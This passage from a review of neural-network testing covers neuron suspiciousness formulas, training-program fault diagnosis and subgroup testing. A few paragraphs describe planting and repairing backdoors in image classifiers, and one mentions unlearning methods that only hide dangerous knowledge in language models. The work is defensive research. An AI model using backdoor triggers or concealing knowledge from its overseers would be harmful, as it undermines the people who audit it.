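| Ochiai | 18 / √(20 × 38) ≈ 0.65 | 10 / √(20 × 15) ≈ 0.58 |
| D* with exponent 2 | 18² / (20 + 2) ≈ 14.7 | 10² / (5 + 10) ≈ 6.7 |

B is eight times as likely to be active on a failure as on a pass, while A is only 3.6 times as likely. Tarantula's score depends only on this ratio, so it ranks B first. Ochiai and D* scores also depend on how many of the failures a neuron is active on, so they rank A first. For example, a neuron that is active on only one image, a failure, gets the maximum score of 1 under Tarantula but 0.22 under Ochiai. Eniser and colleagues used D* with an exponent of 3, which increases A's lead over B to 265 against 67.

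### What happened when DeepFault excited the neurons

DeepFault uses gradients to alter an image. The gradient for a pixel measures how much a neuron's activation would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. DeepFault averages the gradients of the selected neurons and shifts each pixel accordingly, by at most 10% of its range.

Eniser and colleagues tested six small networks. Three classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with accuracies of 95% to 96.6%. The other three are convolutional networks that classify photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as dogs, birds and cars, with accuracies of 70.1% to 76.1%. For comparison, they selected neurons at random, spread over the layers roughly as the suspicious ones were. The table shows the networks' accuracy, in per cent, on images that DeepFault altered to excite ten neurons. The networks had classified all these images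 correctly before the alteration.

| Network (dense hidden layers) | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 30 | 23 | 20 | 23 | 75 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 25 | 40 | 23 | 26 | 86 |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 20 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers of 128 | 20 | 16 | 90 | 79 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 layers of 256 | 47 | 47 | 100 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 layer of 512 | about 62 | 88 | 92 | 91 |

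On MNIST, all three formulas selected neurons that were far more effective at causing errors than randomly chosen ones. On CIFAR-10, D* did no better than random selection. Eniser and colleagues found that it mostly selected neurons in the early layers, which have less influence on the final decision.

Part of the gap on MNIST may come from averaging the gradients. On the network with eight layers, accuracy after exciting random neurons was 39% with one neuron and 87% with ten, presumably because exciting different neurons can require opposite changes to the same pixel. These changes may conflict less for neurons that are often active together. But averaging can't explain the whole gap, because the gap was also large with a single neuron. Exciting one neuron chosen with Ochiai lowered accuracy on the three MNIST networks to between 10% and 20%, compared with 39% to 59% for one chosen at random.

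The CIFAR-10 results are weaker than they look. Averaged over all settings, Tarantula changed the photographs 32% to 67% more than random selection did, depending on the distance measure, and bigger changes should cause more errors. Ochiai's changes were no larger than random selection's, so its success on the first two CIFAR-10 networks is more convincing. But on the third, with 50 neurons, Ochiai's images gave a loss (a measure of how far off the predictions are) of 0.04, compared with 0.48 for random neurons, so Ochiai's images were easier to classify.

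Eniser and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons are insufficiently trained and partly responsible for the networks' errors, but their experiment shows only that the neurons strongly influence the output. For example, a neuron that responds correctly to the closed loop of a 9 will be active on the 4s that the network misreads as 9s and inactive on most other 4s, so it will get a high score for the class "4". Exciting it will make the network misread more 4s as 9s. Yet the neuron may be working correctly, and the network needs it to recognise 9s.

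The rankings are also based on few failures. An MNIST network with 96.6% accuracy misclassifies 340 of the 10,000 test images, or about 34 per class. These errors probably have several causes, such as bad handwriting, unusual shapes and wrong labels, but DeepFault counts them all as one kind of failure. A challenge set might be a better source of failing inputs because it targets one suspected weakness.

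### Where the comparison with programs breaks down

A tester cannot find the mistake by inspecting a suspicious neuron, as a programmer can by inspecting the 0.20 in the fee program, because nobody wrote the neuron for a purpose. This also makes the rankings hard to evaluate. Software researchers often measure how much of the ranked list a programmer would have to inspect before reaching a known bug. For ordinary classification errors there is no known faulty neuron, so Eniser and colleagues had to judge their rankings indirectly, by the errors that the altered images caused.

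Another difference is that a line of code either runs or doesn't, while a neuron can be slightly or strongly active. The threshold determines whether a neuron counts as active, so changing it can change the ranking. In the example above, suppose a higher threshold leaves neuron A active on 9 failures and 2 passes and doesn't affect neuron B. A's Tarantula score then rises from 0.78 to 0.95, which puts it ahead of B, although the network hasn't changed.

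The method can also rank only the neurons a network has, and a network that never learned a concept may have none for it. The ranking will then list the neurons behind whatever the network uses instead. In the network that told stars from moons by their position, neurons that respond to position would probably rank highest. They would be a useful clue to the shortcut, but they do what the training data rewarded. Methods that score lines of code have a similar problem when a programmer forgets to write a line, since a missing line can't get a score.

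### Whether neurons have one main job

Knowing which neurons are suspicious would be more useful if people could tell what each one does. For years many researchers doubted that this was possible, because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In the most famous example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most neurons are understandable after all. Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that early researchers in this field studied closely. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job if their positive and negative activations are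 counted separately. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that people can describe the neurons of language models concisely, although some neurons have several modes.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied both what makes a language model's neurons fire and what they contribute to its output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Even a neuron that fires on unrelated inputs can make the same contribution for each. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds the word "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns the writer of the fourth Gospel.

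The "John" neuron would be a problem for DeepFault, because it does this job when its activation is negative. With a threshold of zero or more, DeepFault would record the neuron as inactive whenever it contributed to an error. The small image networks that Eniser and colleagues tested hardly have this problem, because their activation function shrinks negative values to a hundredth of their size.

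Even if each neuron is readable, a failure may involve too many of them for a short list. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Ten neurons are a substantial part of an MNIST network with 150 hidden neurons but a tiny part of what a large language model uses for one token.

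Knowing what a neuron does also doesn't tell us what it should do. A neuron may detect grass perfectly in a network that mistakes grass for cows. The fault is then in how later layers use the neuron, or in the training images.

### Changing the suspicious neurons

A high score shows that a neuron tends to be active when the network fails. To find out whether the neuron contributes to the failures, one has to change it, most simply by switching it off, and see if they go away. If the errors disappear and the correct answers remain, the neuron was helping to cause the errors. If the correct answers disappear as well, the network also needed the neuron to answer correctly. If nothing changes, the neuron may not contribute to the errors, or other neurons may have taken over its role.

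Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, went further and adjusted the weights of suspicious neurons. One failure they repaired was a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give a fixed answer whenever an input contains a certain mark. They planted the backdoor by adding marked pictures to the training data. In one case, a CIFAR-10 network learned to answer "airplane" for any picture with a small patch of altered pixels.

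Their method, SHARPEN, scores neurons by contribution instead of by how often they are active. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's result among its members according to how much each adds, averaged over all the possible ways to assemble the team. Exact calculation would take far too long for a network, so SHARPEN uses a fast approximation. For the backdoor, it compares the network from before the attack with the one from after it on the same marked picture. If S(j) is the contribution of neuron j to the output, the score is

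C(j) = |S_after(j) − S_before(j)|.

SHARPEN finds the layers that changed most, then the neurons that changed most within them. A search algorithm tries batches of random changes to these neurons' weights, drawing each new batch from around the best earlier changes. A change is good if it is small, removes the failure and lowers accuracy only slightly.

To check that the ranking mattered, Sun and colleagues ran the same repair on random neurons and on the lowest-ranked ones. The table shows how much each repair reduced the failure, in per cent.

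| Failure | Top-ranked neurons | Random neurons | Lowest-ranked neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier | 99.12 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Errors caused by tiny, deliberate changes to pictures | 95.00 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Racial disparity in income predictions | 90.80 | 36.36 | 16.67 |

The backdoor had worked on 97.25% of marked pictures before the repair and worked on fewer than 1% afterwards. The network's ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.6%. The repair is much better evidence than DeepFault's altered images, because the same search with the same goal achieved almost nothing on other neurons. The comparison with random neurons is stronger if they came from the same layers as the repaired ones, since changes to late layers usually affect the output more.

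Repairing random neurons, however, removed over a third of the racial disparity, which suggests that the disparity is spread more widely through the network or that there are many ways to reduce it. IDNN, a rival method that nearly switches off the selected neurons by freezing their outputs, also worked fairly well on unfairness. Across five tests, it reduced unfairness by 68.36% on average and accuracy by 3.97%, while SHARPEN reduced them by 78.05% and 1.84%.

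A successful repair doesn't prove that the fault was in the repaired neurons. In one network, the last two layers had the highest scores. Changing them could keep the backdoor from affecting the answer while earlier layers still detect the mark. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) similarly reports that most of the methods it tested for making language models forget dangerous knowledge appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A tester should therefore try a repaired network on new kinds of inputs that might bring the failure back. The result for deliberately altered pictures especially needs this test, because Sun and colleagues took both the repair and the test pictures from one collection of successful attacks. An attacker who designs new changes for the repaired network may succeed more often.

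A planted backdoor is also an easy case because the network can be compared with an earlier version that lacks the fault. Shone and Dunlap make a similar comparison between language models before and after fine-tuning, and report that it helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. But a model that has never understood negation has no earlier version that did. It could be compared with a separately trained model that passes the test, though the two models' neurons would not correspond one to one.

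### Scoring pixels instead of neurons

The same formulas can rank parts of the input. *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepCover, a tool that takes one picture and hides random sets of its pixels, 2,000 times. After each change, it records whether the classifier still gives the original label. Pixels rank high if the label tends to survive when they are visible and to change when they are hidden. (The definitions printed in the paper, taken literally, would rank pixels the other way round, so anyone implementing the method should swap the two groups.) DeepCover then starts with a blank picture and adds the original pixels in order of rank until the classifier gives the original label again. It returns the pixels it has added as the explanation.

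DeepCover needs no access to the network's neurons, and its scores are better evidence of cause than DeepFault's. DeepFault only records which neurons are active on failing images, whereas DeepCover hides pixels at random, as in a randomised experiment, so a link between a pixel and the label is unlikely to be due to something else in the picture. However, the partly hidden pictures look unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier may react to that as well.

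To test DeepCover against a known answer, Sun, Chockler and colleagues pasted part of a picture of a red panda onto 1,000 other pictures. Two classifiers labelled all of these pictures "red panda", so the explanation should be the pasted part. They measured overlap as the area shared by the pasted part and the highest-ranked pixels, divided by the total area the two cover. DeepCover reached an overlap of at least 0.5 on 76.7% of the pictures, compared with 70.7% for Extremal, the best rival tool, and 55.8% for RISE. But RISE was more precise when it succeeded, reaching an overlap of at least 0.7 on 25.7% of the pictures, compared with 9.8% for DeepCover.

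DeepCover also found planted triggers in a face-recognition network with a backdoor. The top 8% of pixels had an overlap of at least 0.5 with the trigger in 80% of cases.

The most useful result for testing concepts comes from a picture that the classifier got right. The network Xception correctly labelled it "cowboy hat", but the explanation consisted of the person's face, not the hat. This suggests a shortcut that held-out accuracy would not reveal. A tester can check for it with new pictures. If the network relies on faces, it should often miss a cowboy hat lying on a table and may label a bareheaded person "cowboy hat". One explanation of one picture doesn't prove that the network relies on faces in general.

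### Scoring regions of a robot's workspace

Kanwal and colleagues applied the formulas to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction such as "Pick up the apple" and produce movements. Their method, VoxelSBFL, divides the space around the robot into small cubes, called voxels. A cube counts as "run" if the tip of the robot's arm passes through it, and it gets a high suspiciousness score if failed attempts pass through it more often than successful ones. A new attempt's risk score is the rank of the most suspicious cube on its path.

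They compared 34 formulas on 96,000 simulated attempts by four models to pick up an object. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Probability |
|---|---|
| Distance from the ideal path (needs the position of the object) | 0.756 |
| Harmonic Mean and Rogot2, the best two of the 34 formulas | 0.704 |
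| Best measure of jerky movement | 0.655 |
| Tarantula | 0.655 |
| Ochiai | 0.471 |

Ochiai worked well on the MNIST networks but was no better than guessing here, probably because most of the attempts failed. If every attempt passes through a cube, for instance near the starting position, the cube's Ochiai score is the square root of the failure rate. For one of the models, which failed 66% of its attempts, that is 0.81. A cube that half of the failed attempts and none of the successful ones pass through scores only 0.71. The cube shared by every attempt ranks higher even though it is harmless, so all attempts get nearly the same risk score. In a digit classifier that fails on 4% of images, a neuron that is always active would score only 0.2. A formula that works well on one problem can therefore fail on another just because the failure rate is different.

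Cube size matters as much as the threshold does for neurons. Tarantula's results for the four models were between 0.51 and 0.55 with the smallest cubes, and between 0.69 and 0.76 with the largest. With the largest cubes, Tarantula was the best formula for three of the models.

Kanwal and colleagues say they measure association, not cause, because no cube is faulty in itself. The simulations varied the object's position, so a suspicious cube may just be near a place where objects are hard to grasp. When they used the same scores for a different task, moving one object near another, the best formula reached only 0.589. A map of suspicious regions from one task therefore poorly predicts where the robot will fail in another.

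## Training programs: locating the coding error behind a bad network

DeepFault ranks the neurons of a trained network by suspiciousness, but the mistake may be in the program that built and trained the network. That program sets the layers, the learning rate, the number of epochs (passes through the training data) and the loss function, which measures how wrong each prediction is. If a developer chooses any of these badly, the program can still finish without an error message and produce a bad network. Fault localisation here means finding the bad choice so that the developer can correct it.

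Jahan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, give an example from the programming forum Stack Overflow. A developer wanted a network to sort pictures of car crashes into minor, moderate and severe, but it got only about 32% right, roughly what guessing achieves with three equally common classes. The accepted answer on the forum named three mistakes:

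- The last layer did not have three neurons, one for each class.
- Its activation function was sigmoid, which puts each output between 0 and 1 separately. With more than two classes it should have been softmax, which makes the outputs add up to 1, like probabilities.
- The loss function did not suit a choice among three classes.

A bad learning rate or too few epochs could have caused the same low accuracy, so the symptom alone does not identify the mistakes.

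### How the tools search

*An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes several tools for finding such coding errors. One of them, DeepLocalize, records the loss, weights, gradients and activations during training and compares them with a list of known failure symptoms, such as numerical errors in a layer. It then reports the type of problem, the layer and the training step, but not which setting to change.

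DeepDiagnosis extends DeepLocalize to detect ten symptoms and suggests fixes for many of them. One symptom is the vanishing gradient, in which the corrections that reach the early layers shrink to almost nothing. For this symptom, DeepDiagnosis suggests adding or deleting a layer, or replacing a sigmoid activation function.

UMLAUT combines monitoring with static checks, which examine the program without running it. Its ten rules of thumb come from sources such as textbooks, lecture notes and blogs. It warns, for instance, about undefined values in the training data, unsuitable activation functions, and suspiciously high accuracy (above 95% after the third epoch).

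Neuralint uses only static checks. It turns the program into a graph of layers and their properties, then checks the graph against 23 rules. One rule forbids giving all the weights in a layer the same starting value. Neurons that start out identical receive identical corrections, so they never learn to do different things.

DeepFD learns from examples to recognise coding mistakes. Its developers took working programs, put up to five mistakes into each, trained both versions, and computed 160 statistics about each training run. They then used these statistics to train three standard classifiers to detect five kinds of mistake: a wrong loss function, activation function, learning rate, number of epochs or optimiser (the method for updating the weights). To diagnose a new program, DeepFD trains it 20 times and lists every mistake the classifiers report.

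### An independent comparison

Humbatova and colleagues tested all of these tools except DeepLocalize on 22 faulty programs. A program called DeepCrime created thirteen of them by adding a single mistake to a working classifier for handwritten digits, photographs or news stories. The other nine come from Stack Overflow and contain one to five mistakes each. DeepFD's developers had collected 58 real cases, but researchers who checked them could reliably reproduce only these nine. Real mistakes often occur together. Many of the real programs listed in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) combine a wrong activation function with a wrong loss function, as the car-crash program did.

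The comparison uses two main measures:

recall = correctly named faults / all faults in the program

precision = correctly named faults / all faults the tool named

One real program had a wrong learning rate, number of epochs, loss function and activation function. DeepFD flagged the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of epochs. It found two of the four faults, a recall of 0.5, and two of its three diagnoses were correct, a precision of about 0.67. The table shows averages over the programs.

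| Tool | Recall, injected faults | Recall, real faults | Recall, all | Precision, all | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 278 s |
| Neuralint | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 9 s |
| UMLAUT | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 41 s |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 14 s |

Each tool found only three or four of the 13 injected faults, although together they found 11. Most of the results that the tools' developers had published were much better. For example, Neuralint's developers reported that it detected 71% of the faults in 34 real programs.

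Even these scores overstate how well the tools perform. UMLAUT recommended softmax for the last layer of 20 of the 22 programs, although in 73% of those cases the layer already had it. Humbatova and colleagues left such advice out of the scores. DeepFD does not identify which layer has the wrong activation function, and its recall would be 0.21 without the two faults where this matters. DeepFD also had an advantage on the real faults, because they come from its developers' own collection, which had influenced their choice of the five kinds of mistake.

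A tool that ignored the program and always listed DeepFD's five kinds of mistake would have beaten all four tools. It would have named 9 of the 13 injected faults and, on average, 81% of the faults in each real program, with an overall recall of 0.74 and precision of 0.25. Choosing this list takes advantage of knowing which mistakes are common in the benchmark, but a tool that examines the program should still do better.

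### Neutrality analysis

A tool may also score badly because the benchmark accepts only one repair. Humbatova and colleagues therefore searched for other repairs that work equally well. They call this neutrality analysis because a change to a program is neutral if the program does no worse on its tests.

1. Train the faulty program ten times and average its accuracy.
2. Make many variants that differ from it in one setting. For example, double or halve the number of epochs, multiply or divide the learning rate by ten, replace the loss function, or delete a layer. Train each variant ten times as well.
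3. Keep the variants that are at least as accurate as the program they came from, and repeat step 2 on the best five.
4. Accept any variant that is at least as accurate as the known repair as an alternative repair. Stop after 48 hours.

The search found an average of 69 alternatives for each injected fault and 28 for each real program, though it found none for four of the 22. When the tools got credit for matching any accepted repair, DeepFD's recall rose from 0.31 to 0.61 and Neuralint's from 0.22 to 0.39. UMLAUT and DeepDiagnosis gained only 0.04 and 0.05.

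In one case, DeepCrime had put a wrong activation function into the news classifier, and Neuralint flagged the loss function instead. This diagnosis counted as an error at first, but changing only the loss function repaired the network equally well. The two functions have to suit each other, so a developer can presumably fix a mismatch by changing either one.

A bad network therefore need not have one true fault. DeepCrime changed a specific setting, but that setting is wrong only in combination with the others. Unlike the rate in the fee program, a learning rate has no correct value given in a specification, and developers judge it by the network it produces.

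The higher recall of 0.61 still overstates how well DeepFD locates faults. Recall is calculated against whichever accepted repair best matches the tool's answer, and one digit classifier had 291 alternative repairs. For the injected faults, DeepFD usually listed three or four of the five kinds of mistake it can report, and a longer list is more likely to match one of the accepted repairs.

### Language models as fault finders

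Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, gave the same 22 programs to GPT-4. The prompt described the task and hinted that the program might have a bad design or bad settings. GPT-4 returned six or seven suggestions on average, and a researcher matched them by hand to the list of fault types. Kim and colleagues repeated each prompt ten times.

| Tool | Recall, known repair | Recall, any accepted repair | Precision, known repair | Precision, any accepted repair |
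|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Neuralint | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

(For DeepFD's precision with any accepted repair, both studies also give 0.41, but the results for the individual programs average 0.37.)

GPT-4 took about 15 seconds per program and did not train anything. It found every injected fault in every repetition, with a precision of 0.36, whereas the fixed list of five mistakes would have a recall of 0.69 and a precision of 0.14. GPT-4 must therefore have used information in the code. It had no such advantage on the real programs. Measured against the known repairs, GPT-4 had a recall of 0.62 and the fixed list would have 0.81, both with a precision of 0.42.

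GPT-4 may have seen the Stack Overflow posts during training, though its lower score on them suggests this did not help much. Kim and colleagues point out that the injected faults cannot have been in the training data. But GPT-4 has probably seen many correct programs for classifying digits, photographs and news, so it could find an injected fault by noticing how the program differs from them. Kim and colleagues similarly attribute its success to the repetitive nature of such programs.

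They also tested repair, on 30 faults this time. They compared three GPT models with random search, with HEBO and BOHB (two methods that use earlier results to choose which settings to try next), and with AutoTrainer, which looks for training problems and applies standard remedies. Their measure was

improvement = (score after repair − faulty score) / (score of known repair − faulty score),

so 0 means no improvement and 1 means as good as the known repair. The median was 1.0 for GPT-4 and GPT-4T, 0.95 for GPT-3.5, 0.55 for random search and HEBO, 0.45 for BOHB and 0.18 for AutoTrainer. The search methods could use 20 times the faulty program's training time.

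The GPT models repaired these programs by choosing good settings, not by finding the fault. The prompt asked for good settings without saying what was wrong, and in early trials, showing the models the faulty settings hardly changed the results. The repaired news classifier had the same accuracy, 81%, for all seven faults injected into it. The 21 injected faults are therefore closer to four separate tests, one for each original program. When the GPT models repaired an injected fault, they made on average only 18% of the changes in the known repair, which is further evidence that very different changes can work.

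The GPT models did badly on three real programs. Random search clearly beat them on two. On the third, no method got accuracy above 13%, while the known repair reached 99%. That repair included a change to how the program prepared its data, which none of the methods could make. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models may do better on all of these tests.

### Recognising the program instead of the fault

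Classifiers like DeepFD can take shortcuts too. Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, collected 5,542 training runs with injected faults from 38 programs. DeepFD and its successor DEFault chose among four kinds of fault, so random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25. Both scored above 0.65 when the training data included other runs of the tested program. Their accuracy fell to 0.32 when Jahan excluded all of that program's runs from training.

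Two controls suggest why. Using the early training measurements, a simple classifier identified which of the 38 programs a run came from 62% of the time, compared with 2.6% for guessing. Jahan then shuffled the fault labels among the runs of each program. With six kinds of fault, accuracy fell only from 47% to 41%, compared with 17% for guessing. The classifier had mostly learned which faults were common in which program. DeepDiagnosis avoids this shortcut because its rules are fixed, but it reported a symptom in every run, so it could not distinguish between kinds of fault.

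Some faults leave the usual measurements looking normal. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Diffusers, a software library for image-generating models. A function merged three sets of weights into one for speed but left the old sets in the model. LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning, then attached its changes to the old sets, which no longer affected the output. The program ran without errors, and the only visible sign was that fine-tuning did not change the model's behaviour.

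Their tool, DEFault++, looks for such faults by measuring the parts of a transformer separately, including how much each part's weights change. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83 for one type of transformer and 0.91 for another, while the older tools scored between 0.28 and 0.70. Half the runs in this test were faulty, so a tool that labeled every run faulty would score 0.67, and only one of the older results exceeds that. DEFault++ detected eight of 11 real faults, including the one in Diffusers, and found the exact cause of four.

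Even a partly wrong diagnosis can help. In a study with 21 participants, the share of correct repairs rose from 57.1% to 83.3% when participants could see the tool's diagnosis. The diagnosis identified the right part of the model in all four scenarios but got the exact cause wrong in three.

### What a diagnosis reveals about a missing concept

All these tools look for training that went wrong, but a network can lack a concept even when its training went as planned. The BERT models failed on HANS because their data lacked counterexamples, so there may have been no coding error to find. The benchmarks do not show whether the tools could help in such a case. Kim and colleagues excluded changes to the training data and faults that hardly lowered accuracy when they chose which faults to inject.

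Neutrality analysis has the same limit, because it treats two repairs as equivalent if they give equal accuracy. By that standard, the 100 copies of BERT were nearly equivalent, despite their very different scores on HANS. A researcher who wants to know which settings affect a concept could run the same search using the score on a challenge set instead of accuracy. The search would then accept only changes that make the network pass the test, though the network may still pass by learning a shortcut.

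A diagnosis is more useful for ruling out broken training, such as Gupta and colleagues' runs that did not converge, before a researcher blames the data or the model class. The Diffusers fault would be especially misleading in an inoculation experiment because neither the ordinary score nor the challenge score would change, and Liu and colleagues interpret that outcome as a fundamental weakness of the model. A researcher who gets this result should first check that fine-tuning changed the model's outputs at all.

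## Tabular classifiers: letting a language model propose the hypotheses

Testing a model for a weakness starts with a hypothesis about what the weakness is. For models that classify loan applications or medical records, the hypothesis can come from a person, a search through the data or a language model. These classifiers use tabular data, in which each row describes a person and each column has a name such as "age" or "income". The names make it easy to turn a hypothesis into a test.

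### Properties written by people

*MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that searches for violations of a property the developer has written down. An "assume" statement defines which inputs the property covers, and an "assert" statement defines what must be true of the outputs. For example, the developer can assume that two applicants differ only in gender and assert that the classifier gives both the same answer.

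1. Collect the classifier's predictions for random inputs.
2. Train a stand-in on these predictions. It is a decision tree or a small neural network, and its inner workings are fully known.
3. Translate the stand-in and the opposite of the property into logical formulas. A solver then looks for a pair of applicants that satisfies both.
4. Try the pair on the real classifier. If it violates the property, keep it as a failed test. If not, add the real predictions to the stand-in's training data and retrain the stand-in.

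Sharma and colleagues tested six classifiers on each of two datasets, census records and German credit applications. One of MLCheck's two versions found the most violations in 10 of the 12 cases, although the two rival tools could not run in two of those 10.

Two of the six training methods were supposed to prevent discrimination. On the credit data, searching with the tree stand-in found about 121 violations for the first method and none for the second, while searching with the network stand-in found none for the first and about 20 for the second. So an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that a property holds. Even a classifier that satisfies the property could discriminate through a column related to gender, such as occupation, because the property only compares applicants with the same occupation.

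Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, introduced a language called NOMOS for properties that compare several runs of a model. In their main example, a person who is refused a loan should still be refused if their income falls. If x′ is the same applicant as x with a lower income, the property is

f(x) = refused ⇒ f(x′) = refused.

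This is a 2-safety property, because it takes two runs to show a violation. Like other metamorphic relations, it can be checked without knowing whether the applicant deserved the loan. Some properties need more runs. In a simulated moon landing that involves chance, Christakis and colleagues required a controller to succeed at least as often in ten tries at an easier landing as in ten at a harder one. This is a 20-safety property, because each check takes 20 runs.

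Each property received 5,000 tests. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, a neural network violated seven of 12 properties and a decision tree violated six. Adding misdemeanours to a person's record lowered the network's predicted risk in about 620 cases but never lowered the tree's. Both models learned from the same records, so the data alone cannot explain the network's failure. On the German credit data, each kind of model violated six of ten properties.

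Six of the properties had no violations in any model, but four of these involved columns that hardly ever affected the predictions. A model can pass such a test by ignoring the column, just as a model that always gives the same answer passes every invariance test.

Developers can also overlook a property that matters. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) proposed collecting descriptions of failures from users, who may notice problems that developers miss. The paper's interviews with ten practitioners suggested that this works only where users understand the input and see the output. For example, people can easily tell when a program has failed to detect their glasses, but a patient usually can't tell that a risk score is wrong.

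### Why searching for weak subgroups misleads

Several tools search the data automatically for subgroups, or "slices", on which a classifier does worse than average. Each comparison is a hypothesis test. At the usual 5% level, a subgroup with no real weakness still has a 5% chance of looking weak. If a tool tests 100 such subgroups, it should expect 100 × 0.05 = 5 false alarms. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is

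1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

Real subgroups overlap, which changes this probability but not the expected number of false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% but makes real weaknesses harder to detect. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 20% of people overall and 32 of the 100 people in one subgroup. The p-value is about 0.003, which is below the threshold for ten hypotheses (0.005) but not for 100 (0.0005). A tester who starts with a few good hypotheses can therefore detect weaknesses that they would miss in a broad search.

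*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) notes that one search tool, Slice Finder, does address this problem by using alpha-investing, which limits false alarms across the search. But no statistical correction can show whether a subgroup, such as people with a certain eye colour and height, is worth knowing about.

### Context-aware testing

*Context-Aware Testing* (Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2024) proposes using background knowledge to choose which subgroups to test. Its system, SMART, gets this knowledge from a language model (GPT-4 in the main experiments).

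1. Propose. GPT-4 receives a description of the task, the column names and a summary of the cases the classifier got right and wrong. It suggests where the classifier is likely to fail and gives a reason. For prostate cancer, it suggested elderly patients, because they often have other illnesses.
2. Turn each suggestion into a condition on the data, such as "age ≥ 72". SMART chooses the cut-off by searching the training data for the split with the largest difference in accuracy.
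3. Try to refute it. SMART compares accuracy in the subgroup with overall accuracy and drops the hypothesis if the difference is not significant. In the prostate cancer example, accuracy for patients aged 72 or over differed by 19 percentage points, so the hypothesis survived. The difference for patients with two or more other illnesses was under three points (p = 0.90), so SMART dropped that one.
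4. Write a report that lists the hypotheses, the reasons and the results.

Step 3 tests only the subgroup's accuracy, not the reason for it. A gap in accuracy also does not necessarily mean that the classifier lacks a concept. For example, if 5% of younger patients and 40% of older patients die, a classifier that predicts survival for everyone is 95% accurate for younger patients and 60% accurate for older ones.

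Steps 1 and 2 both use information about the classifier's errors, so step 3 is a fair test only if it uses fresh data. *Measurement Under Selection* requires this of all such methods. Rauba and colleagues define the subgroups on the training data but elsewhere describe testing them on a validation set, so their results on unseen test data are the safest evidence.

### Results against five search tools

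The table compares SMART with the best of five search tools in each experiment. The accuracy gaps and the counts of significant subgroups come from prostate cancer records. The figures for missed subgroups come from simulated data on reoffending, in which Rauba and colleagues replaced some predictions for chosen groups with random ones.

| Measure | SMART | Best search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap for the top subgroup, logistic regression | 0.37 | 0.26 (SliceLine) |
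| Accuracy gap for the top subgroup, boosted trees | 0.26 | 0.18 (SliceLine) |
| Damaged subgroups missed, one damaged | 0% | 5% (DivExplorer) |
| Damaged subgroups missed, two damaged | 5% | 40% (DivExplorer) |
| Damaged subgroups missed, three damaged | 38% | 68% (pysubgroup) |
| Significant subgroups out of ten after correction, British patients | 8.85 | 2.70 (Slice Finder) |
| Significant subgroups out of ten after correction, American patients | 8.35 | 5.95 (Slice Finder) |

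Counting significant subgroups puts some tools at a disadvantage because those tools return only one or two subgroups. Comparing accuracy gaps is fairer, but the gaps are absolute differences, so a large gap can also mean that the classifier does unusually well on a subgroup.

Rauba and colleagues credit much of SMART's success to step 3, because without it the gap for logistic regression was only 0.17. But the version without step 3 also had GPT-4 guess the cut-offs instead of searching for them, so better cut-offs may account for part of the improvement.

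To measure false alarms, they added random columns to five datasets on loans, breast cancer, diabetes, reoffending and students' results. The search tools often included these columns in the subgroups they reported, while SMART consistently avoided them. In another experiment, all the data were random, and columns such as annual rainfall and favourite colour had nothing to do with the outcome, loan default. SMART reported no weak subgroups, one search tool reported one, and the others always reported the maximum of 20.

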